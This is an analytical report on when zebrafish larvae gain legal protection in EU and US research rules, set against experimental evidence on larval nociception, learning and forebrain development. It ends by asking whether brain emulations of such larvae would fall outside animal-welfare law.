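The decision sets only when governments count a fish, and Article 1(3) still determines when the law protects it. *Legislation on fish research*, which Norway's Norecopa updated in April 2026, notes that neither EU nor Norwegian law gives an exact time when protection begins. Norway is outside the EU but has very similar rules, and laboratories there customarily use 120 hours as well. The UK government's *Use of Standard Genetically Altered (GA) zebrafish (Danio rerio) breeding protocols*, archived in 2022, also used five days for fish at 28°C. Applicants who thought their fish began to feed at a different age had to say when.

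The Commission's Joint Research Centre has used the same line to show that a toxicity test falls outside the law. The test exposes zebrafish embryos to a chemical for up to 96 hours. The centre reasons that the Directive doesn't apply because zebrafish do not feed independently before five days. It also says the test should reduce the number of older fish that laboratories use.

Five days is also an inexact measure. A larva reaches 120 hours at the end of its fifth day of life, so someone who counts the day of fertilisation as day one will be a day out. Fish develop more slowly in cooler water, so two larvae of the same age may be at different stages.

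The biggest ambiguity is in the word "independently". The delayed-feeding experiment by Hernandez and colleagues showed that a five-day-old larva can feed itself but doesn't yet have to. In 2009 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based nutritional independence on when larvae need to eat and set it at eight days, reasoning that the yolk lasts until day 7 and that unfed larvae show signs of ill health only after that. European authorities instead protect larvae from the age at which they can eat, three days earlier.

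### The proposal to start at 72 hours

The European Commission considered starting protection even earlier. The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which campaigns for the use of animals in research, reported that a Commission discussion paper would have moved the point of independent feeding from 120 hours to 72. In a briefing to the Commission, EARA and the European Zebrafish Society called the paper's scientific assumptions "factually incorrect". The Commission accepted this and kept 120 hours.

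The Commission had dropped the idea by 16 May 2022, when EARA published its account. That account comes from the objectors, who said they opposed the change because the new limit would have brought millions more larvae under regulation. They did not explain why the Commission wanted the change.

Zebrafish don't yet feed at 72 hours. Most have only just hatched, and they live on yolk. According to the 2009 NIH guidelines, new hatchlings lack taste buds, a swim bladder, sharp vision and enough control of their movements to catch prey, among other things. Protecting larvae from 72 hours might still have made sense as a precaution, because by then they have usually hatched and can swim away when touched. The law depends on feeding, though, so the objectors only had to show that larvae don't eat at three days, and didn't have to address whether they might feel anything.

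The Commission later revised the parts of the Directive on housing and killing animals, after its scientific committee had called for evidence on how to keep zebrafish. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024), which member states have had to apply since 4 December 2026, limits laboratories to ten adult zebrafish per litre and requires them to avoid keeping one alone for long. It did not change the age at which protection begins. It also allows laboratories to kill zebrafish by plunging them into near-freezing water, but only from 16 days after fertilisation.

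### Counted earlier, protected later

American laboratories have to account for younger larvae than European ones do. The federal policy on research animals covers any live vertebrate. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, which oversees the policy, counts fish as live vertebrates once they hatch, and for zebrafish it sets this at three days. NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish*, revised on 26 August 2026, require the agency's own laboratories to include every zebrafish older than three days in an approved proposal. The University of Wisconsin–Madison interprets the federal rule as covering fish from day 4 onwards.

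According to the same NIH guidelines, however, a seven-day-old zebrafish has not yet developed the neural circuitry needed for "the affective experience of noxious stimuli (pain)", meaning the unpleasantness of pain. The guidelines give this as a reason an animal care committee may want separate figures for larvae between three and seven days old and for fish raised past day 7. Most zebrafish studies end before day 7, so by this account most of the animals in the count cannot suffer.

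The NIH's rules on killing zebrafish depend on the fish's age. Researchers there may kill larvae of 3 to 7 days by putting them in bleach for at least five minutes. Between 8 and 15 days, they must first chill or anaesthetise the fish and then make sure it is dead with another method, such as freezing. After 15 days, chilling or an overdose of anaesthetic is enough. The middle group needs the extra step because fish of that age can survive cold and anaesthetic long after the heart has stopped, and may revive if returned to warm water. The requirement has nothing to do with pain.

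The 2009 version gives a fuller argument for the age limit. The NIH held that an animal can suffer only if it can both detect harm and experience it as bad. It considered the question controversial for adult zebrafish but thought there was enough evidence "to take a cautious approach". For larvae, it cited studies in which learning, responses to reward, social behaviour and fright appeared only in older fish. It concluded that movements in the first week are simple reflexes, and that killing such young larvae with bleach is not a painful procedure.

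Like the argument that Brown and Key defend, this one treats a failure to find evidence of pain as evidence that there is none, so it is only as good as the search. If pain always came with the ability to learn a maze or swim in a shoal, a larva's failure to do either would be good evidence that it feels no pain. But pain might well come before both abilities, and the limited abilities of human newborns don't show that they feel no pain. Adult zebrafish got the benefit of the doubt in 2009, while the lack of evidence about larvae counted against them. The guidelines did not explain the difference in treatment.

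By 2026 the NIH had replaced most of this reasoning with one sentence about circuitry and eleven references, about half of them on the growth and workings of the forebrain. Claiming that the circuits for unpleasant pain are missing requires knowing which circuits those are in a fish. Evidence that the forebrain is immature bears directly on the question if they are in the pallium, as Key's argument would suggest, but much less if Merker is right that the core of feeling is in the midbrain. Birch considered the same age group and decided that scientists do not yet know enough, which seems to describe the evidence better than a flat statement that the circuitry is absent.

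European law and the NIH guidelines treat the same larva very differently. At six days old, a larva in a European laboratory has the legal standing of an adult trout, and a researcher who wants to injure it needs authorisation and has to consider anaesthesia. NIH researchers have to include a larva of that age in their proposal, but the guidelines are based on the assumption that it can't experience anything as unpleasant. At four days, European law doesn't cover the larva unless it is going to grow up. The NIH already counts it at that age, but doesn't give it more care as a result.

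### What the age limit follows

Independent feeding is a practical threshold because people can check it. Laboratories know when their fish were fertilised, to within an hour or so, and anyone can look at a larva under a microscope to see whether it has yolk left or food in its gut. Inspectors cannot check for pain in the same way. A rule that protected larvae "once they can suffer" would leave each laboratory to decide when that was, and laboratories would have reason to choose a late date.

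Feeding and feeling may also go together, although the lawmakers did not make this argument. An embryo living on yolk has few decisions to make, whereas a larva that hunts has to choose what to chase, when to stop and when to flee, and hunger or fear could help it choose. If feelings evolved to guide such decisions, they might appear at about the age when a fish begins to fend for itself. But zebrafish respond to harm well before they eat. An embryo wriggles away from a touch at 42 hours, and if feelings also evolved to help animals escape danger, the same reasoning could support a much earlier date. It could also support a later one, since hunting may be as automatic as a reflex.

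The 120-hour limit also gives laboratories a reason to finish experiments early, since studies that end before it avoid the paperwork that longer ones require. Strähle and colleagues note that researchers regard fish embryos as a replacement for animal experiments because embryos are likely to feel less pain than older fish, or none. The limit puts that assumption into law without anyone having to defend it. Finishing early is a gain if larvae feel nothing at four days, because the work moves from animals that might suffer to animals that don't. But if they do feel something, the rule shifts the harm onto animals that European statistics leave out.

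Animals that the law does not protect also get less attention from welfare researchers. Mocho, Lang and colleagues report in *A Multi-Site Assessment of Anesthetic Overdose, Hypothermic Shock, and Electrical Stunning* that little has been written about how to kill zebrafish younger than five days, and that there are no standard protocols. They think the most likely reason is that national laws often do not protect these larvae. The lack of evidence about pain in very young fish is therefore weak support for the legal age limit, because the limit is probably one reason the evidence is lacking.

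The 120-hour limit may still be set at the right age. It starts protection nine days early if zebrafish begin to feel pain at two weeks, and two days late if they begin at three days. We can't determine when pain begins from the development of the yolk and gut, so the fact that European law protects a five-day-old larva is almost no evidence about whether it can suffer.

### Live animals and emulations

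The fish that researchers use to build an emulation can come under these rules. Recording the brain of a five-day-old larva while its head is fixed in gel counts as a procedure under the Directive if it may distress the animal as much as a needle would. Cutting up the brain afterwards does not count, because the Directive excludes killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues, although the killing must still cause as little pain as possible. The larva that Hildebrand and colleagues sliced was 5.5 days old, and the one in Harvard's dataset was seven. Both were old enough to be protected in Europe, but the NIH guidelines would treat them as too young to find anything unpleasant.

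The emulation has no protection, whatever the age of the fish it copies, because Article 1(3) covers only live animals. Article 4(1) requires researchers to use a method without live animals wherever one would give scientifically satisfactory results, which favours emulations. The European Commission's reporting form for finished projects includes a question about new computer techniques that could replace animals. A laboratory that simulated a thousand injuries in an emulated larva could therefore report a thousand fewer procedures on fish, and no committee would have to consider whether the emulation suffered.

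Lawmakers could not fix this just by adding emulations to the list in Article 1(3). An emulated larva has no yolk to use up and no gut to open, and if the model doesn't grow, it stays at the age of the fish it copies. Lawmakers would need to know whether a larval brain of that age can produce pain, a question the feeding rule has so far let them avoid.

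## What five-day-old larvae do when they are harmed

Researchers can expose larvae to something harmful and compare their responses with those of adult fish. They usually do this at five days, when larvae swim well and are just short of the age at which European law protects them. Of the six studies of painkillers given in water that Rocha and colleagues could compare, five used larvae of this age.

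### Acid in the water

The largest of the six comes from the University of Liverpool, where Sneddon was then working. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction in activity by noxious chemical stimulation is ameliorated by immersion*, put 25 larvae at a time into a plate of small wells, one to a well. The plate's mesh floor let the tank water through. After half an hour they filmed the larvae for ten minutes, injected acid into the tank through a hidden tube, and filmed for another ten. They used 18 plates, or 450 larvae, for each treatment. One control group got tank water instead of acid, and another was left alone.

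They used acetic acid, which is in vinegar, and citric acid, which is in lemons. The larvae's response depended on the acid and its strength:

| Added to the water | pH | Time larvae spent moving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or tank water | 7.2 | No change |
| Acetic acid, 0.01% | 3.6 | Rose |
| Acetic acid, 0.1% | 3.3 | Fell |
| Acetic acid, 0.25% | 3.1 | Fell |
| Citric acid, 0.1% | 3.1 | Rose |
| Citric acid, 1% | 2.8 | Rose, but no more than in controls |
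| Citric acid, 5% | 2.6 | Rose |

Adult zebrafish and trout swim less after an acid injection, so the researchers focused on the drop in activity. They kept new larvae in a dissolved drug for half an hour before filming, then added 0.1% acetic acid. Activity did not drop in larvae given aspirin at 2.5 milligrams per litre, lidocaine at 5 or morphine at 48. At 1 milligram per litre, aspirin and lidocaine did not prevent the drop, and morphine made the larvae more active than before. Flunixin, an anti-inflammatory drug that works in several mammals, did not prevent the drop at either dose, and at the lower dose activity fell further than with acid alone.

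The effect of the acid was modest. Based on the study's test statistics, a randomly picked larva from the 0.1% group lost more activity than a randomly picked control about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The study counted each larva as a separate result, although 25 shared a tank and a dose of acid, which makes the findings look more certain than they are.

The acid changed only one measure. It did not affect speed, acceleration or distance, which the software also recorded. The researchers had hoped to use wall-hugging, a common sign of anxiety in fish, as a measure, but undisturbed larvae also moved towards the walls over time.

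Earlier work had found that water this acidic kills larvae after two hours or more, so they may have moved less because the acid was poisoning them. Poisoning doesn't explain why painkillers helped, though. The strongest acetic acid also had a smaller effect than the 0.1% solution, which is hard to explain by either poisoning or pain, because a larger dose should be both more poisonous and more painful.

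The drug results are also open to doubt. Lidocaine numbs, so a larva may have kept swimming because it could not detect the acid. Morphine can sedate, and a sedated larva already moving little would have less activity to lose when the acid was added. The researchers filmed every larva in its drug before adding the acid, but no group received a drug without acid afterwards. Aspirin's effect is harder to explain by numbing or sedation, but two drugs of the same family have failed in larvae, flunixin in this study and ibuprofen in a separate study of heat.

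### More movement or less

Lopez-Luna and colleagues interpret the fall in activity as a sign of something like pain, and the rise as an attempt to escape. Either could be true, but if both more and less movement count as responses to harm, almost any result would fit their account.

Ohnesorge, Heinl and Lewejohann (2021) make this criticism more generally in *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish*, though they accept that there is growing evidence of pain in fish. They write that swimming activity alone cannot show pain, because it goes up in some experiments and down in others and no theory predicts which. A larva may also move less simply because it is injured. Larvae dipped in 45°C water for five seconds could barely swim, but their nerve fibres had also degenerated. They swam normally again about two days later, after the fibres had begun to regrow.

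Steenbergen and Bardine (2014) put larvae in much weaker acetic acid for three minutes, which made them more active. Steenbergen later gave larvae mild electric shocks, which made them less active. Ohnesorge and colleagues list the opioid buprenorphine as effective in both cases, and say that naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cancelled its effect in the acid experiment. A drug that only sedated larvae could have hidden the rise in activity after acid, but it would have made the fall after a shock worse. Buprenorphine therefore seems to act on nociception, as it does in mammals.

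### Frightened larvae

Stress can stop adult zebrafish from responding to painful treatment. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, tested whether the same is true of larvae. Before adding 0.1% acetic acid, they left some larvae out of water for a minute. They exposed others to alarm substance, which is released by injured fish skin and warns other fish of a predator, and a third group to caffeine, which can make zebrafish anxious.

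Exposure to air or to alarm substance made larvae swim more slowly and for less of the time. Larvae exposed to either one and then to acid behaved much as they had before. The researchers suggest that fright had reduced nociception, as it does in mammals, where it lets an injured animal flee without stopping to tend its wound. If so, the larvae's response to acid is not a fixed reflex.

The results fit this explanation poorly. A system that damped the response to acid would explain why the acid had no effect on frightened larvae, but not why the effect of the fright also disappeared. Caffeine alone had no effect, yet larvae given caffeine did not respond to the acid either. The researchers also concede that they can't tell whether the larvae detected the alarm substance.

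The acid result is doubtful. According to the abstract, acid lowered swimming speed, but according to the results section, it raised speed and lowered only the time spent active. The test of time spent active compared ten plates of larvae in acid with ten control plates and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The paper reports an overlap score of 38 and a p-value below 0.001. Elsewhere, it reports the same score for ten plates of larvae that also had lidocaine, but with a p-value of 0.39, which is correct for groups of that size. Unless the acid group was larger than reported, the study doesn't show that acid made larvae less active, so it can't show that fright prevents that response.

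### Choosing between two temperatures

Activity is a crude measure, because a larva in a well full of acid cannot escape the acid. Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish*, let larvae choose between two temperatures. They put each larva in an oval pool two centimetres long that lay across two metal plates. One plate kept its half of the pool at 28.5°C, the temperature at which the larvae were raised, and the other made its half warmer or cooler. In four minutes of filming, larvae avoided water only 3°C warmer or 4°C cooler than the temperature they were raised at.

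The researchers then soaked larvae for ten minutes in a weak solution of the compound that gives mustard oil its sting. The larvae avoided mild warmth more strongly than before and preferred water at 22.5 to 26.5°C to their usual 28.5°C, although untreated larvae avoid the cooler end of that range. After a stronger dose and a rinse, larvae still preferred cooler water at first, but their preference returned to normal within an hour.

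Buprenorphine removed the avoidance of both heat and cold, and naloxone restored the larvae's aversion to heat after mustard oil. Curtright and colleagues tested seven more drugs that relieve pain in people or rodents, and four of them reduced the extra aversion to warmth. Gabapentin and ibuprofen did not, and neither did a drug whose target zebrafish seem to lack. Seven drugs that are not painkillers, including an antihistamine and a blood pressure drug, did not change where larvae went, even when the drugs slowed the larvae down. An anaesthetic abolished the avoidance of warmth, and a paralysing drug removed the extra aversion caused by mustard oil, but unlike the painkillers, both also stopped larvae from swimming normally.

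This is much better evidence than the acid study because it controls for sedation and the drugs that work are largely the ones that work in mammals. For example, the antidepressant amitriptyline reduced the extra sensitivity after mustard oil but did not change ordinary avoidance of heat. It has the same selective effect in mammals.

But a larva might end up in the cooler half without choosing it. Woodlice gather in damp places partly because they walk faster where it is dry, and larvae swim faster in hot water. Any animal that moves faster in bad places than in good ones will spend more time in the good ones, even if it never compares them. That could explain much of the avoidance of heat, but not the avoidance of cold, because untreated larvae kept out of cool water even though they swam at about the same speed there as in their usual water.

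In the mustard oil experiment, the compound probably made the larvae's heat sensors more sensitive, so that water at 28.5°C registered as too hot. The larvae may then have left it, as they usually leave hot water, so this experiment also doesn't show a trade-off like that of the goldfish that weighed food against shocks.

### A drug that makes larvae seek harm

The same laboratory in Seattle later used the two-temperature test to look for new painkillers. Esancy, Conceicao and colleagues (2023), in *A novel small molecule, AS1, reverses the negative hedonic valence*, screened 3,752 compounds on larvae soaked in the mustard compound. Only three changed where the larvae went. Two weakened the larvae's avoidance of warm water, as ordinary painkillers do, but with the third, AS1, the larvae swam into it and stayed there.

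AS1 had the same effect without mustard oil. The hotter the water, the more the larvae preferred it, up to 37.5°C, which the paper describes as lethal. At an intermediate dose, they showed no preference. The team then put the mustard compound into jelly along one wall of a square dish. Untreated larvae kept away from that wall, while most of those on AS1 swam straight to it. Larvae on AS1 also lost their usual aversion to darkness. With nothing harmful in the dish, larvae on AS1 spread out evenly, so the drug does not seem to be rewarding by itself. It works through D1 receptors, which respond to dopamine, a chemical that helps drive reward in mammals.

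The larvae on AS1 could evidently still detect heat, because they were more attracted to hotter water. So between detecting heat and moving, the larva's nervous system classifies heat as something to avoid, and a drug can reverse that classification. A simple reflex has no such stage. Differences in swimming speed can't explain the whole result, because the larvae swam directly to the jelly.

This is the best evidence so far that five-day-old larvae have something like the unpleasantness of pain, as distinct from the sensation itself. Esancy and colleagues say AS1 reverses "hedonic valence", meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, but they measured only movement, as approach and avoidance. A reversed response doesn't require feeling, since a thermostat can be rewired to heat a room when it is hot instead of when it is cold.

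### What the touch reflex explains

Zebrafish respond to touch long before they have much of a brain, and Key cites this as a reason not to infer feeling from their behaviour. About 21 hours after fertilisation, an embryo twitches its tail when touched, although its forebrain is not yet a distinct structure. Slightly later, it responds to touch with a few tail strokes and a short burst of swimming. It still escapes this way when its spinal cord is cut off from its brain, so the escape requires no more feeling than the reflex that pulls a paralysed person's leg back from a burn.

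A reflex of this kind could explain why larvae become more active in weak acid and swim faster in hot water. Lopez-Luna and colleagues call the rise in activity a nociceptive reflex. A reflex could also explain part of the effect of painkillers, because opioids act in the spinal cord as well as in the brain.

A spinal reflex explains the other results less well. It would make a larva swim when the acid arrived, but wouldn't obviously make it less active for the next ten minutes. It also can't easily explain why a larva avoids cool water without changing speed, or swims towards mustard oil after a dose of AS1. Those larvae have to steer by what they sense, which almost certainly involves the brain.

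Key could reply that larvae might choose between temperatures using inborn brain circuits below the forebrain, to which he attributes most of what fish do when harmed. Goldfish without a forebrain still escape shocks, and many can learn to avoid them. Esancy and colleagues saw unusual activity in parts of the forebrain when they combined AS1 with heat, but that doesn't show that the choice depends on those parts. Repeating the two-temperature test on larvae without a forebrain would show whether the choice depends on it.

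None of these experiments tested whether a larva remembers where something hurt it, or whether it will give up food or company to get away. Lopez-Luna and colleagues said in 2017 that researchers would need evidence of learning from harm, and of what happens in the larva's brain, before deciding whether larvae this young should be protected. Adult zebrafish have entered a bare chamber to reach a painkiller, but larvae have not been shown to do anything comparable.

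Larvae are capable of more than reflexes in settings that don't involve harm. *Eat, flee, freeze* (Wang and Baier, 2025) describes work showing that simple images can make a larva hunt, flee or freeze, depending on the image. Larvae also stop responding to a harmless stimulus that keeps recurring, which the 2025 review *Habituation learning* calls the simplest kind of learning that doesn't involve linking one thing with another. A sceptic could explain both abilities without assuming that larvae feel anything.

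### The paradox of replacement

The Liverpool team's main recommendation was that other researchers study pain in five-day-old larvae instead of adults. Animal research has long followed the "3Rs", set out by Russell and Burch in 1959, which ask scientists to replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use and refine their methods to cause less suffering. The acid study defines replacement as avoiding animals that British law protects, so using five-day-old larvae instead of adults counts as replacement.

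According to the project's description in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the team planned from the start to compare the responses of "non-protected larval stages" with those of adults. The larvae would count as a good substitute for adults if they responded to harm in the same way.

Sneddon's case that adult fish feel pain rests largely on how they respond to harm and to painkillers. If those responses are good evidence of pain in adults, they are also some evidence of pain in larvae, and using larvae instead of adults may just move the pain to animals without legal protection. If larvae can respond the same way without feeling anything, the responses are weaker evidence of pain in adults too. Larvae are better substitutes when they closely resemble adults, but that resemblance also makes it harder to justify leaving them unprotected.

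Both 2017 papers ask whether five-day-old larvae should be protected and conclude that more evidence is needed. A statement on the University of Liverpool website, *An alternative pain research model?*, is less careful. It says that the researchers had "confirmed that larval fish are capable of experiencing pain", then recommends using larvae to spare adults. It also misreports the results, saying that the weakest acetic acid lowered activity and the strongest raised it. The animal welfare network AWRN asked in a short notice about the study whether the law should protect larvae too.

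One possible answer is that the larvae are a model of nociception only. Curtright and colleagues more or less take this position, writing that pain may be too complex to measure in animals and that their test measures nociception. This is consistent, and it may be enough for finding drugs, since a compound that stops larvae from avoiding heat is worth trying in mammals whether or not larvae feel the heat. But a model of nociception can't replace adults in experiments on whether fish suffer, or how much, which are the experiments for which the paradox matters.

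Ohnesorge and colleagues argue that using larvae as a model of pain amounts to accepting that larvae can feel it, and that it would be unethical to withhold painkillers because the law doesn't address the question. They accept that young larvae count as a replacement for animal experiments "at least formally", but want researchers to use methods without live animals wherever possible. An emulated larva would be one of those methods. But if its builders recommended it as a model of pain because it avoided heat and responded to simulated morphine just as a real larva does, by the same argument they would be accepting that it can feel pain.

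Ramos, Balasch and Tort (2021), in *About Welfare and Stress in the Early Stages of Fish*, also want better care for larvae that the law doesn't cover. They think painkillers could help, but warn that drugs can affect a developing animal. Tricaine, the usual anaesthetic for zebrafish, can disturb cartilage growth and cause cell death.

The acid study exposed about 6,300 of its roughly 7,200 larvae to acid. If there were a 1% chance that five-day-old larvae feel pain, and each larva's pain were as bad as an adult's, the expected harm would be equivalent to about 63 adult fish in pain. Whether using larvae instead of adults was worthwhile depends on how many adults it spared and how much pain a larva can feel, if any.

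## How developed the larval brain is at five to seven days

Hildebrand's team and Harvard mapped larvae no more than seven days old, which the NIH considers too young to find harm unpleasant. None of the eleven papers the agency cites for this mentions pain in its title. They are about how the forebrain grows, when young fish begin to learn, when they start to seek company, and whether they will swim towards morphine. Judging whether a larva is too immature to suffer requires knowing what those papers found, at what ages, and how the findings relate to pain.

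### When zebrafish start to learn

The main study of learning, *Ontogeny of Classical and Operant Learning Behaviors in Zebrafish* (Valente, Huang and colleagues, 2012), tested fish from seven days old to adulthood. A screen under the tank showed a different pattern beneath each half. For half an hour, a fish got a brief electric shock every second it spent over one of the patterns. The researchers then turned off the shocks and scored the fish from 0 if it ignored that pattern to +1 if it always avoided it. They used new fish at each age. Consistent learning began in the third week, and by the sixth nearly every fish scored close to +1.

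In a second test, the fish showed learning a week later than in the first. The shock reached the whole tank just after one of the patterns appeared, so the fish couldn't escape it, and the researchers then checked whether the fish avoided that pattern. They trained the same 17 fish as a group from day 7 to day 42 and saw no reliable learning until the fourth week. Valente and colleagues suspected that the method had hidden earlier learning, because fish in a group can disturb one another and each test without shocks may have taught them that the pattern was harmless.

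The researchers were also cautious about the first test, because some larvae scored high before the third week and the youngest may not have been able to tell the patterns apart.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Contrast Modulates Operant Learning Responses in Larval Zebrafish*, found that the choice of pattern strongly affects how many larvae learn. They trained larvae of 7 to 10 days in a similar tank, where one half of the floor was always plain grey and the larvae were shocked in the other half. When the shock half was black, 50% of the larvae learned to avoid it. When it was a dark or medium grey, between 21% and 28% did. Only 3% did when it was slightly darker than the safe half, and the result was the same when it was a black-and-white checkerboard with the safe half's average brightness. Valente and colleagues had deliberately given their larvae patterns of similar brightness,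 which may be why so few of them learned.

Larvae prefer light, so a larva that avoids a black area may not have learned anything. Yang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the trained larvae with larvae that got no shocks and larvae that got shocks at random times. Even so, larvae probably learn to avoid the dark more easily than something neutral, because they already dislike it.

Other researchers have taught larvae different things in the first two weeks. Mark Aizenberg and Erin Schuman at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research taught larvae to associate a light with a touch, as described in *Cerebellar-Dependent Learning in Larval Zebrafish*. According to the review *Standardizing Zebrafish Behavioral Paradigms Across Life Stages*, the youngest larvae to learn from this kind of training were 6 dpf. It also reports that at 7 and 14 days a larva's ability to learn from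 shocks depends on its size, so body length may be a better guide to learning ability than age. *Learning and visual discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish* reports that larvae trained with food from 8 to 12 dpf could even tell a figure from its mirror image.

In the experiment closest to pain, researchers warmed eight-day-old larvae that were held in place with their tails free, and the larvae learned to get relief by moving their tails. *Learning and memory formation in zebrafish*, which reviews this work, reports that activity in the cerebellum and the habenula became linked in a new way as the larvae learned, and that the change matched their decisions. In mammals, the habenula responds to bad outcomes.

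The claim that zebrafish can't learn until their third week is therefore out of date, although there is less evidence of learning before seven days. The tests also differ so much in difficulty that the age at which zebrafish appear able to learn depends largely on the test. In 2009 the NIH supported its statement about learning with a study in which fish had to find food on alternate sides of a tank. Fish can do this at six to eight weeks old but not at three to four. If failing this task meant that a fish could not suffer, zebrafish would be unable to suffer for their first month, yet the NIH set its cutoff at eight days.

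Valente and colleagues also point out that rats and mice cannot learn from shocks and similar signals until two to three weeks after birth. Few people would consider that reason enough to operate on a one-week-old rat without an anaesthetic.

### Company and morphine

Dreosti, Lopes and colleagues (2015), in *Development of social behavior in young zebrafish*, put each fish in a small chamber with two arms. After 15 minutes they placed one or three siblings behind glass at the end of one arm, and measured where the fish spent the next 15 minutes. Two-week-olds clearly preferred the arm with a view of the siblings, and three-week-olds preferred it strongly, with some hardly leaving it. One-week-olds had a very weak preference for three siblings and none for a single one.

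Shen, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Establishment of a Three-Chamber Social Preference Assay in Larval Zebrafish*, found a clear social preference at 14 dpf but none at 7. However, they tested only 15 to 18 larvae at 7 dpf, while Dreosti and colleagues tested more than a hundred, and a sample that small could easily miss a weak effect. *The zebrafish subcortical social brain as a model* also dates the first attraction to 6 or 7 dpf and describes it as growing stronger each day.

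Social behaviour has little to do with pain. Octopuses live mostly alone, but British law protects them because of evidence that they can suffer. Social behaviour may be a sign that the forebrain is maturing, but that is relevant to pain only if pain depends on the same parts of the forebrain.

Seeking out a drug is more relevant, because it shows that an animal can want something. In *A choice behavior for morphine reveals experience-dependent drug preference*, Bretaud, Li and colleagues (2007) let larvae choose between plain water and water containing morphine. Larvae that had already been exposed to morphine spent more time in the morphine water. Drugs that block either opioid or dopamine receptors weakened this preference, and so did a mutation that leaves larvae short of certain dopamine and serotonin neurons. The larvae were 14 to 20 days old, so the experiment is good evidence of a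 working reward system by that age, but it doesn't show whether larvae have one at five days.

### How much forebrain a larva has

Most of the NIH's other references are about the forebrain, especially the pallium. Dirian, Galant and colleagues, in *Spatial Regionalization and Heterochrony*, marked dividing cells in young zebrafish and looked for their descendants in older ones. They found that cells near the midline begin making neurons in the embryo, and that these neurons form the dorsomedial pallium, the upper and inner part. The outer part, the lateral pallium, comes from a small pool of cells that only multiply at first, then start producing neurons at 5 dpf. So a larva of the age usually mapped already has a dorsomedial pallium but has barely begun to form the lateral one.

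New neurons settle around the old ones, roughly as a tree adds rings. In *Life-Long Neurogenic Activity of Individual Neural Stem Cells and Continuous Growth*, Furlan, Cuccioli and colleagues traced the rings back to a core that forms in the embryo, and found that the same stem cells keep adding to them in adults. The rings aren't equivalent to the layers of the neocortex. Genes that mark particular types of neocortical cell in mammals or birds were either scattered across the rings or active only where new neurons form.

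The pallium grows throughout a zebrafish's life, so its growth at seven days doesn't distinguish a larva from an adult. The same is true of the rest of the brain. *Conserved and Divergent Features of Adult Neurogenesis in Zebrafish* reports 16 zones in the adult brain where cells divide and produce neurons. Adults have far more neurons than larvae, but nobody has worked out how many would be needed to feel pain.

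The NIH also cites a study of fear, *Identification of a neuronal population in the telencephalon essential for fear conditioning* (Lal, Tanabe and colleagues, 2018). The researchers bred strains of zebrafish, each with a different group of neurons silenced by botulinum toxin. They put the fish in a tank with two compartments and turned on a green light ten seconds before a shock. Normal fish learned over five days to cross to the other compartment when the light came on. Of the 30 strains that survived to adulthood, 16 learned poorly. In two of those, the silenced cells were mainly in the part of the pallium that many anatomists match with the mammalian amygdala.

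These fish still swam normally and noticed the light. When the researchers added alarm substance from the skin of other zebrafish, the fish darted about and then froze, but for less time than usual. Losing the cells therefore mostly affected learned fear and left much of the inborn response intact.

Lal's fish were between five months and a year and a half old, so the experiment shows what adults need in order to learn fear, but not when the cells start working. If anything, the evidence suggests that they start early. The genetic marker Lal and colleagues used to find these cells is already active in the upper forebrain of one-day-old embryos, and the cells lie in the medial part of the pallium, which forms first. But a cell can carry the marker long before it does its adult job. The toxin was also present from an early age, and Lal and colleagues acknowledge that it may have disturbed the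 brain's development.

Newer recordings suggest that the pallium is active within a week. In a preprint from February 2026, Marquez-Legorreta, Fleishman and colleagues recorded the brain activity of six-day-old larvae and then measured the activity of 41 genes in the same cells. According to *Reading the brain*, a blog post about the work, some neurons in the upper lateral pallium, which may correspond to the mammalian hippocampus, had activity that followed the task. Dirian found that the lateral pallium starts producing neurons only at five days, so either neurons about a day old were already active, or the active cells were in the inner strip of the lateral region, which grows with the first wave.

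Some evidence also suggests that the larval brain is organised like a mammal's on a large scale. He, Morra and Naumann (2025), in *A tiny vertebrate reveals brain-scale network functions*, describe work by Légaré and colleagues, who recorded activity across the larval brain and compared it with the wiring. Larval networks had several of the main features mapped in human brains, which makes it harder to think of a larva as a set of separate reflexes. But the study compared larvae with mammals, so it doesn't show whether a fly's brain would match just as well, and it wasn't about pain.

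In *Investigating Neural Architecture and Connectivity in the Larval Zebrafish Forebrain*, Koç (2026) uses images of a seven-day-old brain to trace the connections from the preglomerular nucleus, which passes sensory signals to the pallium. In preliminary results, these connections vary a lot in structure, which suggests that the nucleus does more than relay signals. Koç also reports that the same laboratory has found an orderly hierarchy in the zebrafish forebrain, with regions laid out as maps that handle sensory information in different ways.

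If that is right, it counts against Key's claim that sensory signals spread diffusely across the fish pallium. The pallium would still have no layers or minicolumns, though, and the same may not be true at seven days.

### Responses to harm deeper in the brain

Parts of the brain outside the pallium also matter. Oxytocin is a hormone that also carries signals between neurons, and at five days the larva's oxytocin neurons already reach the hindbrain and spinal cord. *Oxytocin Signaling Acts as a Marker for Environmental Stressors in Zebrafish* reports that Wee and colleagues found these neurons drive the larva's defence against harm at 6 to 8 dpf. Many of them respond to harmful stimuli, and they act through the brainstem to produce large, vigorous bends of the tail.

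The response may be more than a reflex with a longer route, because it changes with social cues. In a later study, *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, researchers stimulated the receptor that detects mustard oil in larvae 8 to 10 days old. Larvae that had first been in water from a tank of close relatives made fewer large tail bends, and oxytocin neurons in one part of their hypothalamus responded less. The same circuit affects how much larvae eat when they are alone.

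So a larva's reaction to harm depends partly on its other circumstances, as it does in people and rats. The finding also makes the social experiments look less decisive. Dreosti's one-week-olds took little interest in the sight of other fish, but larvae only slightly older respond to chemicals from their relatives, which a test of sight alone would miss.

*The hypothalamic NPVF circuit modulates ventral raphe activity during nociception* describes a second group of neurons in the larval hypothalamus, which become less active in response to harmful stimuli. These neurons connect to the raphe, a serotonin-releasing cluster in the brainstem, where the same stimuli increase activity. The connection is already visible at 5 dpf. In people, serotonin influences both mood and pain, but it also has many functions that involve no feeling.

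The habenula is more likely to be linked to unpleasantness. Fish of three to five weeks need it to learn to avoid shocks, according to the review *Learning and memory in zebrafish larvae*, and it helps with avoidance learning in mammals too. The heat experiment suggests that it is already involved at eight days. The oldest mapped larvae were a day younger, so the habenula may not work the same way in the brains that researchers would emulate.

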